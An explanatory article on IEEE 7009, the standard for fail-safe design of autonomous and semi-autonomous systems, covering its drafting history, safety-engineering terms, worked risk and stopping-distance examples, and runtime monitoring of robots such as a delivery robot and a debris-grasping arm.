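# IEEE 7009: the standard for fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems

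## The standard, its history and the safety terms it relies on

IEEE 7009 is a technical standard for designing machines that act on their own all or part of the time, so that a failure does not lead to unacceptable harm. Its full title is *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that produces standards, published it on 5 July 2024. It came out of project P7009, which IEEE approved in June 2017.

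*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. A mobile robot that a person steers by remote control is not autonomous, but it becomes semi-autonomous if it has a built-in control unit that decides on its moves. The boundary is blurry because a robot may plan its own path towards a goal that a distant operator has set.

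IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, addressed to developers, users and regulators. According to the document that started the project, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), systems that remain operational after "an intended or unintended malfunction" can harm users, society and the environment, and the people who build, install and run them need clear technical criteria for ending an operation that has gone wrong. The word "intended" leaves room for sabotage as well as accidents. A delivery robot whose brakes have failed, for example, may keep driving.

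Use of the standard is "wholly voluntary", in the words of the legal notice that IEEE attaches to its standards, for instance in IEEE (2016), a standard for radio links between vehicles. Under the same notice, IEEE does not itself test or verify the contents of its standards, and complying with a standard does not by itself mean complying with the law. A government can still give a standard force by writing it into a regulation, as can a customer by writing it into a contract, but Fisher and colleagues point out that regulators never use many of the standards that exist.

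### How IEEE makes a standard

IEEE publishes three kinds of document that it calls standards, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022). A standard proper contains mandatory requirements. A recommended practice gives the procedures IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending any of them. IEEE 7009 is a standard proper, but its requirements are mandatory only for an organization that chooses to claim that its product conforms.

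The process begins with a project authorization request (PAR), which states the title, scope and need for the proposed standard. A committee for new standards reviews the request and advises the IEEE Standards Association's Standards Board, which approves or rejects it. An approved project normally has four years to finish. A working group writes the draft, which usually takes from six months to more than three years.

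The draft then goes to a ballot. P7009 followed what IEEE calls the individual method, in which participants speak and vote as technical experts, not for an employer. Such a ballot has at least ten voters, who either belong to the IEEE Standards Association or pay a fee to take part. According to IEEE, a draft passes if at least 75 percent of the votes are in favour. The working group must address and document every objection.

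After the ballot, a review committee examines the paperwork and recommends that the Standards Board approve or disapprove the standard. The IEEE Standards Association's *Gaining the Final Approval* explains that this committee checks only whether the group followed the process. The voters judge the technical content. An editor then corrects the language without changing the meaning, and IEEE publishes the standard. The approval of IEEE 7009 is therefore good evidence that a balanced group of interested experts agreed on its text, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a robot to the standard and seen it fail safely.

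A standard stays active for ten years after board approval, so IEEE 7009 is active until May 2034. The responsible committee must reaffirm, revise or withdraw it before then.

### The 7000 series

P7009 is one of a family of projects, numbered from P7000 upwards, that grew out of IEEE's work on ethics. In April 2016 IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which it said aimed to move the debate about such technologies past both paranoia and uncritical admiration. The Initiative wrote a long document of recommendations called *Ethically Aligned Design* and encouraged its members to propose standards projects based on their work. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the document's second version credits the Initiative's members and *Ethically Aligned Design* with inspiring the P7000 working groups, which anyone could join free of charge.

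The first project, P7000, covered a process for handling ethical concerns during system design. Others covered the transparency of autonomous systems (P7001), data privacy (P7002) and algorithmic bias (P7003). IEEE announced P7009 to the press on 20 November 2017, together with P7008 and P7010, in a statement that Intellectual Property Watch reprinted as *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017). P7008 covered "nudges", the open or hidden suggestions by which a machine may influence people's behaviour or emotions, and P7010 covered measures of human well-being.

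Most of the other projects in the series address what a correctly working system might do to people, such as profiling them or treating them unfairly, whereas P7009 addresses systems that have stopped working correctly. Engineers had studied that problem for decades before anyone spoke of AI ethics, and P7009's sponsors reflect this. The main sponsor is the IEEE Reliability Society, which works on keeping equipment running and understanding why it breaks. The joint sponsor is the IEEE Computer Society, through its committee on software and systems engineering standards.

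Many documents covered the safety of braking systems, but far fewer covered machines that decide for themselves when to brake. According to the 2017 request, no other standards or projects had a similar scope. Three years later, Fisher and colleagues surveyed standards for robots, medical devices, cars and other fields, and concluded that most offered little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

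### From request to publication

IEEE's form for P7009 is dated 5 May 2017 and was approved on 15 June. The planners expected about 30 active participants, a first ballot in December 2018 and a finished draft ready for review in October 2019. Their scope included procedures for certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention these procedures.

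| Step | Planned in 2017 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization request | | 5 May 2017 |
| Project approval | | 15 June 2017 |
| Ballot opens | December 2018 | November 2023 |
| Ballot ends | | March 2024 |
| Draft goes to the review committee | October 2019 | between March and May 2024 |
| Standards Board approval | | 20 May 2024 |
| Publication | | 5 July 2024 |

The working group's first chair was Danit Gal, then a scholar at Peking University. Ken Wallace, a member from the beginning, served as vice-chair and became chair in 2020, according to IEEE SSIT's *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024), the announcement of Wallace's lecture on the finished standard. Outside the group, Wallace ran software engineering for the naval ships division of BAE Systems, a British defence company. Gal stayed with the project, and a profile on the Carnegie Council's site, *Danit Gal*, lists Gal as its vice-chair.

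The ballot opened almost five years later than planned. Drafting had taken more than six years, about double the longest time IEEE calls usual. The original authorization was due to lapse on 31 December 2021, so the project must have received an extension. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), a progress report that Gal and Wallace co-wrote during the drafting period, set out the group's objectives and the issues still under discussion. It worked through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one, which suggests that the group wanted a text that would suit both.

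From December 2022 the group used a formal list of published literature, which it called an evidence base, to help members review drafts before the ballot. The list grew from 263 sources in the first version to 322 by June 2023, according to Wallace's short guide to it, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the standard. A later version of the list, which also covers work on an extension of the standard, has 505. Nearly three quarters of these are systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the existing research on a question, and only 14 percent are individual empirical studies.

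Such an evidence base is unusual enough to be worth having, but it does not show that each requirement in the standard rests on evidence. Wallace cautions that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the text. Once the draft reached a vote, the ballot took about four months, less than the six months that IEEE treats as a usual minimum between opening a ballot and submitting for review.

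Volunteers wrote the standard, which is just over forty pages long. IEEE charges for most of its standards but provides this one free, as part of a programme covering its standards on AI ethics and governance.

### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

Fail-safe design draws on an older vocabulary in which ordinary words have narrow meanings. Introducing a renewed form of the Global Initiative agreed in 2023, the IEEE Standards Association observes that safety is a well-established concept in reliability engineering, but that people often misunderstand it when they apply it to technology closely tied to society. According to *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019), the terminology of any standard reflects the context in which it was written and tends to go out of date within the standard's lifetime. A few terms, though, keep fairly steady meanings across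 most of safety engineering.

Suppose a 40-kilogram delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements. A sensor measures how hard its brakes grip, and the control software uses the reading to decide how early to start slowing down. Rain gets into the sensor's housing and corrodes an electrical contact.

The corroded contact is a *fault*, which is a defect or abnormal condition in some part of a system. Faults can go unnoticed for a long time. This contact still carries a signal in dry weather, but one wet morning the signal freezes at its last value. That event is a *failure*, because the sensor has stopped doing what it is required to do.

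Whether a problem is a fault or a failure depends on how much of the machine is being considered. The delivery robot's sensor has failed, but the robot as a whole only has a fault. It is still delivering parcels and may continue for an hour before it has to brake hard. The robot fails when it needs to stop at a kerb and does not. That hour matters a great deal in fail-safe design because it gives the software time to detect that the sensor's reading has not changed for ten minutes and stop the robot.

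Farrell and colleagues name three origins of failure in autonomous systems: wear in components, the stresses of the operating environment, and inadequacies in the system's model of that environment. For example, a robot with no broken parts can still fall down steps that were built after its map was made. Conventional machines seldom fail this way because they do not act on a model of their surroundings.

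A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and *harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. Here the hazard is a heavy robot with unreliable brakes on a street that pedestrians use. The hazard exists even when the street is empty, but harm occurs only if the robot hits someone or something.

Engineers normally list hazards before they choose protective measures. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, includes a case study of a drone that inspects underground mines so that people do not have to. Satellite positioning does not work there, and the drone may also lose its radio signal. The hazards on the project's list included flying too close to a surface and colliding with the mine's structure, with fire or explosion as the worst outcome. The protective measure was the ability to retrace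 its path and land by itself after a failure. Cutting the power, the obvious response for the pavement robot, would have made the drone fall.

### Risk, and how much of it to accept

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Some invented numbers show how an engineer might estimate it for the robot. Say the brake sensor fails once in every 10,000 hours of operation. In one case out of five the robot then has to brake for a person before anyone notices the fault, and in one out of ten of those cases it hits and injures the person. Multiplying these gives the rate of injury:

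1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per hour

If robots injure one person per half a million hours of operation, a company with 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, would have an injury about every 50 days.

The company now fits a second sensor and programs the robot to stop whenever the two readings disagree. If this catches 99 percent of sensor failures in time, the rate falls to one injury in 50 million hours, or one in nearly 14 years for the whole fleet. The risk that remains after protective measures is called the *residual risk*. It is never zero, and the measure may create new hazards, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a road crossing.

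The 99 percent figure also assumes that the two sensors do not fail together. If both sit in the same leaky housing, rain that ruins one may well ruin the other, and their frozen readings may even agree. The mine drone project separately analyzed dependent failures, in which one cause or one breakdown disables several parts.

A widely used test for deciding when the residual risk is low enough comes from British safety law, which requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under this test, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a third sensor might cost the robot company £200 per machine, or £200,000 for the fleet, and remove almost all of the remaining risk. Over a working life of five years, it would prevent about 0.37 of an injury, at a cost of some £550,000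 per injury avoided. The company can reasonably decline to add the sensor if the typical injury is a bruised ankle, but that decision becomes very hard to defend if the typical injury is fatal.

The P7009 group's literature search terms, which Wallace reproduces, included ALARP, "harm" and shortened forms of "risk", "tolerable" and "unacceptable". These terms don't show for certain how the requirements are worded, but they fit the way the group writes about safety elsewhere. *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, IEEE's project page for the extension now in progress, refers to preserving "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Safety in this sense allows for acceptable risk, so a fail-safe robot may still fail and may, on rare occasions, hurt someone.

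This arithmetic depends on the failure rate of one in 10,000 hours. A manufacturer can measure this rate for a brake sensor by running several hundred identical sensors until they break. Nobody has an equally good method for the software that decides where the robot goes. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it is present in all 1,000 robots but may show up only in a street unlike any the developers tried. Farrell and colleagues regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem for similar reasons: autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict, and most current practice still follows methods developed for more conventional machines.

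## What the standard counts as a fail-safe

The classic fail-safe is the railway air brake. Modern trains use a system derived from a design that George Westinghouse patented in 1869. A pump on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills an air tank on each carriage. Full pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. When the pressure falls, a valve on each carriage uses air from that carriage's tank to push the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose or a broken coupling also lets air out and applies the brakes. In the simplest kind of air brake, compressed air from the locomotive pushes the brakes on, so a burst hose leaves the train unable to stop.

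The loss of pressure itself applies the brakes, so no sensor or computer has to detect the burst hose. The design also relies on a stationary train being safer than a moving one, which is nearly always true, although a train on fire in a tunnel is an exception. The air brake is fail-safe against a loss of pressure in the pipe, but not against an empty tank. Because the tanks slowly leak, the crew of a parked train must also set handbrakes.

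### Fail-safe and related terms

Engineers have several similar terms for what a system does when something in it goes wrong.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system enters a state in which the risk of harm is acceptable | A train brakes when its air pipe bursts |
| Fail-secure | The system goes on protecting whatever it guards | A vault door stays locked in a power cut |
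| Fail-operational | The system keeps its main function, at least until it can stop safely | An airliner flies on to an airport after losing an engine |
| Fault-tolerant | A fault in one part does not make the whole system fail | A data store with duplicate disks loses a disk but no data |

Fail-safe and fail-secure requirements can conflict. If an electric lock on an office door releases in a power cut, people can escape from a fire, but thieves can get in. Designers often solve this with a lock that always opens from the inside. A delivery robot needs both properties. If it loses power, its wheels should stop (fail-safe) and its parcel compartment should stay locked (fail-secure).

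The boundary between "fail-operational" and "fault-tolerant" is less clear. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), which compares published definitions, treats fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational designs as different kinds of fault tolerance. A fail-degraded system can still operate safely with reduced performance. Writers disagree most about "fail-operational", and the paper identifies three main groups of definitions. Some require the system to keep a core function only so that it can reach a defined state, which nearly all of them call the safe state. Under these definitions, an airliner that loses an engine and diverts to the nearest airport is using fail-operational design to reach a fail-safe result.

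### What the usual definition leaves open

Most definitions in the taxonomy describe a fail-safe system as one that moves into a safe state when a failure occurs, but they differ on what has to be safe. Most refer to the system or subsystem under analysis, so the safe state for a set of brakes might be "on". Others require the vehicle and its occupants to be safe, which rules out locking the brakes in the fast lane of a motorway. Even this wider definition leaves out pedestrians, and some systems, such as delivery robots, have no occupants.

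The definitions also differ in how the system reaches the safe state. Under one definition, someone outside the system can bring it there, or it can get there passively, for example by rolling to a halt. This matters for semi-autonomous machines because a remote operator's stop button provides no protection if the failure has also cut the radio link.

The system also has to stay in the safe state. One source in the taxonomy requires a further measure, such as an external reset, before the system can leave it. For example, the delivery robot's corroded brake sensor freezes in the rain and may start working again as it dries out. Without a reset rule, the robot would set off again with the same bad contact and fail in the next shower.

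The American standards body ASTM defines "fail-safe" to cover only normal and expected kinds of failure. In December 2024 it opened a work item, *WK93066*, that would extend the definition to every kind of failure. The proposal also notes that EN 13814, a European standard for amusement rides, defines the term differently, which makes it harder to align the two sets of rules.

A definition limited to expected failures excuses designers for failures they didn't imagine, while a definition that covers every failure excludes almost everything, including a train with empty air tanks. A claim that a machine is fail-safe therefore means little until the designer says which failures it covers. For a conventional machine, engineers can list those failures by going through the parts and working out how each could fail and what would follow. This takes time, but it is feasible because a machine such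 as a brake has a limited number of parts.

### Why autonomy strains the idea

An autonomous machine can cause harm while every part on the list is working. Suppose the delivery robot has brakes that springs clamp shut whenever the power or the control signal disappears, on the same principle as the train's. It travels at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is

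d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the grip between tyres and pavement, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. On dry paving, with a μ of about 0.6, the robot stops in roughly half a metre. On ice, with a μ of about 0.1, it needs more than 1.4 metres. A robot that starts braking one metre from the kerb therefore stops comfortably in summer and slides into the road in winter, with its brakes clamped shut exactly as the designer intended.

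Ice is a hazard for conventional vehicles too, but a human driver can see it and slow down. When a vehicle chooses its own speed, its designers have to anticipate the ice or give the vehicle a way to recognize conditions they did not anticipate. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues point out that a changed environment can invalidate earlier test results, because the system is then working outside the assumptions behind those tests. Their examples are people carrying umbrellas, who may be under-represented in the training images, and new types of street furniture that did not exist when developers collected the data.

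One remedy is to restrict where the machine may go. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed for. A warehouse robot's domain may include flat floors, good lighting and no children. The workshop report treats such limits as a sensible engineering choice that often makes certification possible, but warns that designers can constrain a system so tightly that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. The limits also work only if something enforces them. A fence can keep a robot inside a warehouse, but it can't enforce a limit on conditions such as ice on a pavement.

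The machine may also be wrong about its surroundings. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A car that made this mistake might brake hard in moving traffic, creating a danger through the very action a fail-safe would normally take.

Such mistakes vary in how dangerous they are, so two recognition systems could each misread one sign in a thousand and still present very different risks. In another of the report's examples, a car that misreads a give-way sign as a stop sign halts unnecessarily, but one that misreads it as a 30 mph speed limit may drive straight through the junction.

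These cases lack the air brake's main advantage, which is that the fault itself triggers the brakes. When a hose bursts, the change in pressure stops the train. But a robot with a wrong map sends out the same healthy signals as a robot with a correct one, so nothing triggers the brakes. Some other component, such as a runtime monitor, has to compare the robot's behaviour with what the designers expected, and that component can also be wrong.

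A protective shutdown caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket's two navigation units used software from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault, so the software shut down the affected unit and relied on the other one. But neither unit had a broken part. Both ran the same software, and the other unit had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

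Stopping would not have helped the rocket in any case. Participants in the 2026 workshop distinguished *passive safety*, in which a system remains safe if it does nothing, from *active safety*, in which it takes only actions that do not "intentionally lead to an unsafe state". A stationary train is passively safe, but a drone in mid-air is not. The word "intentionally" makes the definition of active safety surprisingly weak, because a robot that unintentionally drives down a flight of steps missing from its map still meets it.

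The car industry divides these problems between two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. According to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), one covers the safety of a vehicle when its systems fail, and the other covers its intended behaviour when there is no fault. *The Safety of Autonomy* says the second, on the "safety of the intended functionality", is meant to show that a vehicle's nominal behaviour is safe. A corroded brake sensor falls under the first standard and an icy kerb under the second. Whether IEEE 7009 covers both depends on what it counts as a failure.

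### What IEEE 7009 requires

Wallace describes IEEE 7009 as a "requirement-based framework" for designing fail-safe systems. In IEEE standards, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" marks something permitted.

A useful requirement gives an inspector something to check, unlike "The robot shall be safe." An invented one for the delivery robot might read: "If the two brake sensors disagree for more than half a second, the robot shall stop within one metre and shall not move again until a technician resets it." This identifies the failure, the safe state and the condition for leaving that state, but it still needs to specify the surface on which the robot must stop within one metre.

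Requirements may also apply to how people design a product, without setting limits for the product itself. According to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, gives guidance on how to address safety during design, testing and other work but sets no pass or fail criteria for safety. The published scope of IEEE 7009 suggests a similar approach, because it refers to methodologies and tools, not levels of performance (IEEE, 2024). A standard for every kind of autonomous machine could hardly set a single stopping distance or maximum failure rate for all of them.

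IEEE's public record of the standard includes its scope and a list of subject terms, but not its definition of "fail-safe", its individual requirements or its conformance rules. Any details about them here are inferred from that record and the working group's other publications.

The record's 28 index terms include odd entries such as "Integrable" and "Material Practices", so software may well have extracted them from the text. They reflect the standard's vocabulary fairly well but reveal little about its requirements.

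The list includes "Failure Events", but also "Anomalous Behavior", "Behavioral Anomalies" and "Onset of Behavior", which would hardly be needed in a standard that covered only broken parts. IEEE 7009 therefore probably requires designers to prepare for a machine that departs from its expected behaviour, whether or not anything has broken. The group's other work supports this reading. The progress report on P7009 by Farrell and colleagues includes inadequate models of the environment among the causes of failure, and P7009.1, the IEEE project to extend the standard, has "Anomalous Behavior" in its title.

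On this reading, IEEE 7009 would apply to the robot that slides off an icy kerb and to the car that brakes for a picture on a bus, if the designers had described the expected behaviour in enough detail. It would be less help if the expected behaviour were itself dangerous. For example, the designers might choose 1.5 metres per second as a suitable speed for a crowded pavement, and the robot might knock over a small child at exactly that speed. The mistake would then be in the designers' decision, not in any anomalous behaviour by the robot, and the car industry's second standard addresses that kind of problem.

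The index terms also include "Acceptable Risk", "Unacceptable Risk", "Residual Risk" and "Tolerance Factor". They suggest that a mechanism counts as fail-safe if the risk that remains after a failure is acceptable. Engineers sometimes apply a stricter test, which requires that a failed system be at least as safe as it was before the failure. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a quiet side street fails this test because it is now an obstacle, but it might well pass one based on acceptable risk.

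Engineers can estimate how often a delivery robot will injure people, but someone still has to decide how many injuries a town should accept in exchange for faster deliveries. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for system failures, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the definitions behind this phrase, under which a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

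Laws and regulators sometimes settle that question, but how much they settle depends on the industry, as the contrast between the progress report's two use cases implied. The index terms also include "Regulatory Context" and "Consideration of Context."

Two robots from the 2026 workshop report show how much industries can differ. One inspects areas of a nuclear site that contain radioactive material. It needs a safety system that runs alongside its control system but is physically separate, with enough duplication to survive a failure. The other is a household assistant at the University of Hertfordshire, whose users can combine its existing behaviours into new ones. The nuclear engineers have to fit any new standard around the rules they already follow. A general standard could make more difference to makers of household robots, who have fewer rules to follow.

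Autonomous systems can pose a high risk even when they are lightly regulated. Farrell and colleagues report that a group at the workshop scored the systems in its case studies from 0 to 5 on several characteristics. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk, while scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. The scores were the participants' subjective judgements, but they support the case for a standard that does not depend on a strict regulator already being in place.

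The published scope also says people should design fail-safe mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". These qualities matter more for an autonomous machine than for an air brake. A burst hose is enough to explain why a train stopped, but if a delivery robot stops in the road and a cyclist runs into it, investigators need to know what the robot detected, which component ordered the stop and who was responsible for that component. "Responsible Stakeholder" is another of the index terms, so the standard may well require developers to identify the person or organization responsible.

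Wallace evidently expects the standard to apply to machines that use artificial intelligence. IEEE SSIT announced that the November 2024 lecture on the standard would focus on how it and its extensions could deal with safety problems from a "Cambrian explosion" of AI-powered autonomous systems. Farrell and colleagues are more cautious, and their workshop report groups IEEE 7009 with ISO 26262 as "initial guidance". Two of the workshop's organizers, Farrell and Luckcuck, had written the progress report on P7009 with Wallace.

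### The evidence base and its search terms

Version 2.1 of the working group's evidence base contains 505 sources, about a fifth of a larger collection that began as an aid to decisions in industry. Most are systematic reviews and individual studies, but Wallace also counts 44 standards, 20 summaries and six sources of operational information. Some of the 505 sources relate only to the extension, including many papers on how hospitals report and learn from mistakes.

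Much of the list concerns ways to detect trouble, with surveys of anomaly detection, fault diagnosis and software that checks a system while it runs. It also includes the official reports on the Ariane 5 launch, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the loss of Air France flight 447. Wallace added these three in version 2.1, after IEEE had published the standard. That update brought in material the group had been able to consult earlier. One entry is a well-known spoof medical review from 2003 that looked for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. Including it is fair because engineers often have good reasons to trust a safety device that nobody has tested in a controlled trial.

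To find sources for the standard, the group searched its collection for 40 terms, many shortened to catch several forms of a word. A full stop stands for any single character. Most of the terms describe problems or ways of noticing them, such as "anomal.", "deviat.", "detect." and "monitor". A few seem to describe responses, including "inhibi." for inhibiting an action, "moderat." for moderating one and "recover." for recovery. For the delivery robot, these might mean refusing to enter a road, slowing down on a wet pavement and returning to normal service after a fault clears. "Preser." is probably there for "preserve", which also appears in the scope of P7009.1.

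None of the 40 terms refers to shutdown, stopping or human override. The group may therefore have thought of a fail-safe as a range of responses, with shutdown as only one of them. The query took shape over several years of discussion, so its wording probably reflects the group's interests to some extent.

The standard may still address shutdown, even though the query for IEEE 7009 has no term for it. Wallace describes a query as only one starting point for finding sources, and the group did not limit its reading to the results. The query also has no term for "hazard", yet "Hazardous Situations" is among the standard's index terms.

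## Recognising anomalous behaviour and intervening

A train's brakes apply automatically when a brake hose bursts, but a delivery robot with an outdated map needs a component to detect that its behaviour has gone wrong. This component is usually a *runtime monitor*, which checks a system's behaviour against stated requirements during operation. Detection doesn't prevent harm unless the system also responds, so a triggered fail-safe depends on five steps: observing the system, comparing its behaviour with a requirement, judging the risk, intervening and confirming the result.

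### From observation to intervention

Suppose a delivery robot must slow by at least 3 metres per second for every second it brakes. The monitor first has to measure how quickly the robot is slowing down. Wheel speed would be misleading on ice, where the wheels lock and the robot keeps sliding, so the monitor needs a sensor that measures the motion of the robot itself.

The monitor then compares the measurement with the requirement. On ice the robot slows by only about 1 metre per second each second, which clearly violates the requirement. This step needs requirements that a machine can check. One case study in Farrell and colleagues' 2026 workshop report describes a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly. Because no sensor measures whether a person is "ready", the requirement refers to the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure, which sensors can measure. All three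 must be right before the handover.

The next step is to assess the risk. Weak braking poses little risk in an empty square but is dangerous two metres from a road. Simple monitors skip this step and treat every violation as dangerous.

Whether the intervention is a stop or something milder, the monitor needs the authority to override whatever is controlling the machine, which may be a person. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) give the example of a vehicle that disobeys its remote operator to avoid a collision when the operator mistakenly drives it towards an obstacle. The vehicle is right in this case, but it would be wrong if the "obstacle" were a plastic bag and the operator were steering away from a cyclist. McDermid and Parsons recommend written procedures to ensure that operators understand the vehicle's situation before sending it commands.

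Finally, the design needs a way to confirm that the intervention worked. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) suggests a timer for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear waste pond. If the robot's software does not avoid a collision in time, the timer triggers a simpler response, such as cutting power to the propellers.

Recognising an anomaly and intervening both take time. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second on dry paving needs about 0.2 metres to stop once its brakes grip. If it is one metre from the kerb, it has 0.54 seconds to detect the problem and get its brakes to grip. A rule that intervenes only after two sensors have disagreed for half a second uses nearly all of that time.

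The problem is worse if part of the process happens in a distant control room. McDermid and Parsons point out that radio links suffer from delays, interference and lost connections. Designers usually allow for a short loss of contact, after which the machine must carry out a planned response without help.

### Anomalies, failures and hazards

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what is expected. It often accompanies a failure or a hazard, but each can occur alone.

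- **An anomaly alone:** A delivery robot takes a long detour because a street market has blocked its usual route. Nobody expected this, but nothing has broken and nobody is in danger.
- **A failure alone:** The robot's battery gauge stops working, and the robot switches to a second gauge as its designers intended. A part has failed, but the robot behaves as expected and remains safe.
- **A hazard alone:** Robots from two companies wait for each other on a narrow pavement, and pedestrians step into the road to get past. Every robot is doing what its designers specified.

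McDermid and Parsons warn that machines that all meet their specifications can create an unsafe situation together. A monitor on a single robot would probably not detect this, because that robot's behaviour violates no requirement. Someone has to examine records from the whole fleet or listen to complaints from pedestrians.

A monitor that treats every unusual route as dangerous will stop a robot that is coping well, such as one finding its way around a street market. False alarms like this are a particular problem with detectors that learn normal behaviour from past data instead of checking a written requirement. A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27 percent of normal ones lie that far out, so a sensor that takes one reading per second would raise about ten false alarms an hour. Designers can reduce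 this number by widening the limits or waiting for several odd readings in a row, but the detector will then miss more real problems or find them later.

### When most alarms are false

Even a monitor with impressive figures can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a dangerous anomaly occurs in one of every 10,000 operating hours. The monitor catches 99 percent of these anomalies and raises a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, the expected numbers are:

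real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

share of alarms that are real: 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, because normal hours far outnumber dangerous ones. Improving the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would barely change this share. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about a tenth of its present level.

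A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, completes 10,000 hours of operation a day. If the robots stop at every alarm, the fleet will have about eleven stops a day, ten of them for false alarms. Each robot will stop only about four times a year. Since only 9 percent of stops prevent anything, stopping at every alarm makes people safer only if the expected harm from a stop is less than 9 percent of the expected harm from ignoring a dangerous anomaly. If one ignored dangerous anomaly in 50 injures someone, stopping reduces injuries only if fewer than about one stop in 550 causes a similar injury. A slow robot on a pavement could well meet that condition. A car that brakes hard on a motorway might not, and a drone that switches off its motors in mid-air almost certainly would not.

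False alarms can also lead operators to turn off a monitor that had a high detection rate in testing. Anderson and Dennis warn that a safety device that triggers too often wears out its parts and encourages operators to ignore or disable it.

A second monitor with the same figures can help or hurt, depending on how designers combine the two. The results below assume the monitors err independently.

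| Arrangement | Dangerous anomalies caught | Alarms per 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 99% | 11 | 9% |
| Two monitors, and both must agree | 98% | 1 | 99% |
| Two monitors, and either is enough | 99.99% | 21 | 5% |

Requiring two monitors to agree almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of missed anomalies. Anderson and Dennis's pond robot instead acts if either its image recognition software or a separate collision sensor detects an obstacle. This makes sense for a robot that can respond by steering away, since an unnecessary turn does little harm. But two monitors that share a camera are not independent, because a single camera fault can affect both.

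### Monitoring a robot that catches space debris

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) tests runtime monitors on a robotic arm for catching spent rocket stages in orbit. The arm's software uses a depth camera to find a good place to grip the engine nozzle. A two-fingered gripper then closes on the nozzle, and the arm pulls the stage closer.

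The researchers wrote 20 requirements using FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens over time. They used mathematical proof to check a model of the software that chooses the grip, and generated monitors for eight of the requirements. They neither proved nor monitored three others. One of these required the target to be motionless before the arm touches it. The target was stationary in the laboratory, but the researchers accept that a real mission would need a way to check this.

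One monitored requirement was that the arm must grasp the target at the chosen point. The logical version is

■(grasp ⇒ near)

where ■ means "at every moment so far" and ⇒ means "implies". The monitor starts with the verdict "satisfied so far". When the gripper closes, the verdict changes to "violated so far" until the next data show whether the gripper is near the chosen point. If it is, the verdict changes back. If it isn't, the verdict becomes a permanent "violated". The monitor cannot give a permanent "satisfied" until the run ends, because the next grasp might be in the wrong place.

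The team ran the capture in a simulator and on a physical test bed, where a second robotic arm carried the target and imitated its movement in weightlessness. In one experiment they reduced the gripping force from the required 180 newtons to 40. The target slipped out of the gripper while the arm was pulling it. The monitors for gripping force and pulling distance both reported violations about 134 seconds after the arm first detected the grasp.

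This is a modest success, because the experiment involved a single fault and one requirement directly specified the quantity that the researchers had changed. The monitors read log files after each run and had no means of intervening. Even a live warning might have come too late to save the capture, since the log shows that the target was lost immediately after the weak grip. Farrell and colleagues call live monitoring a straightforward extension, and it probably is, but it would add only the first two of the five steps. They left the handling of failures to later work.

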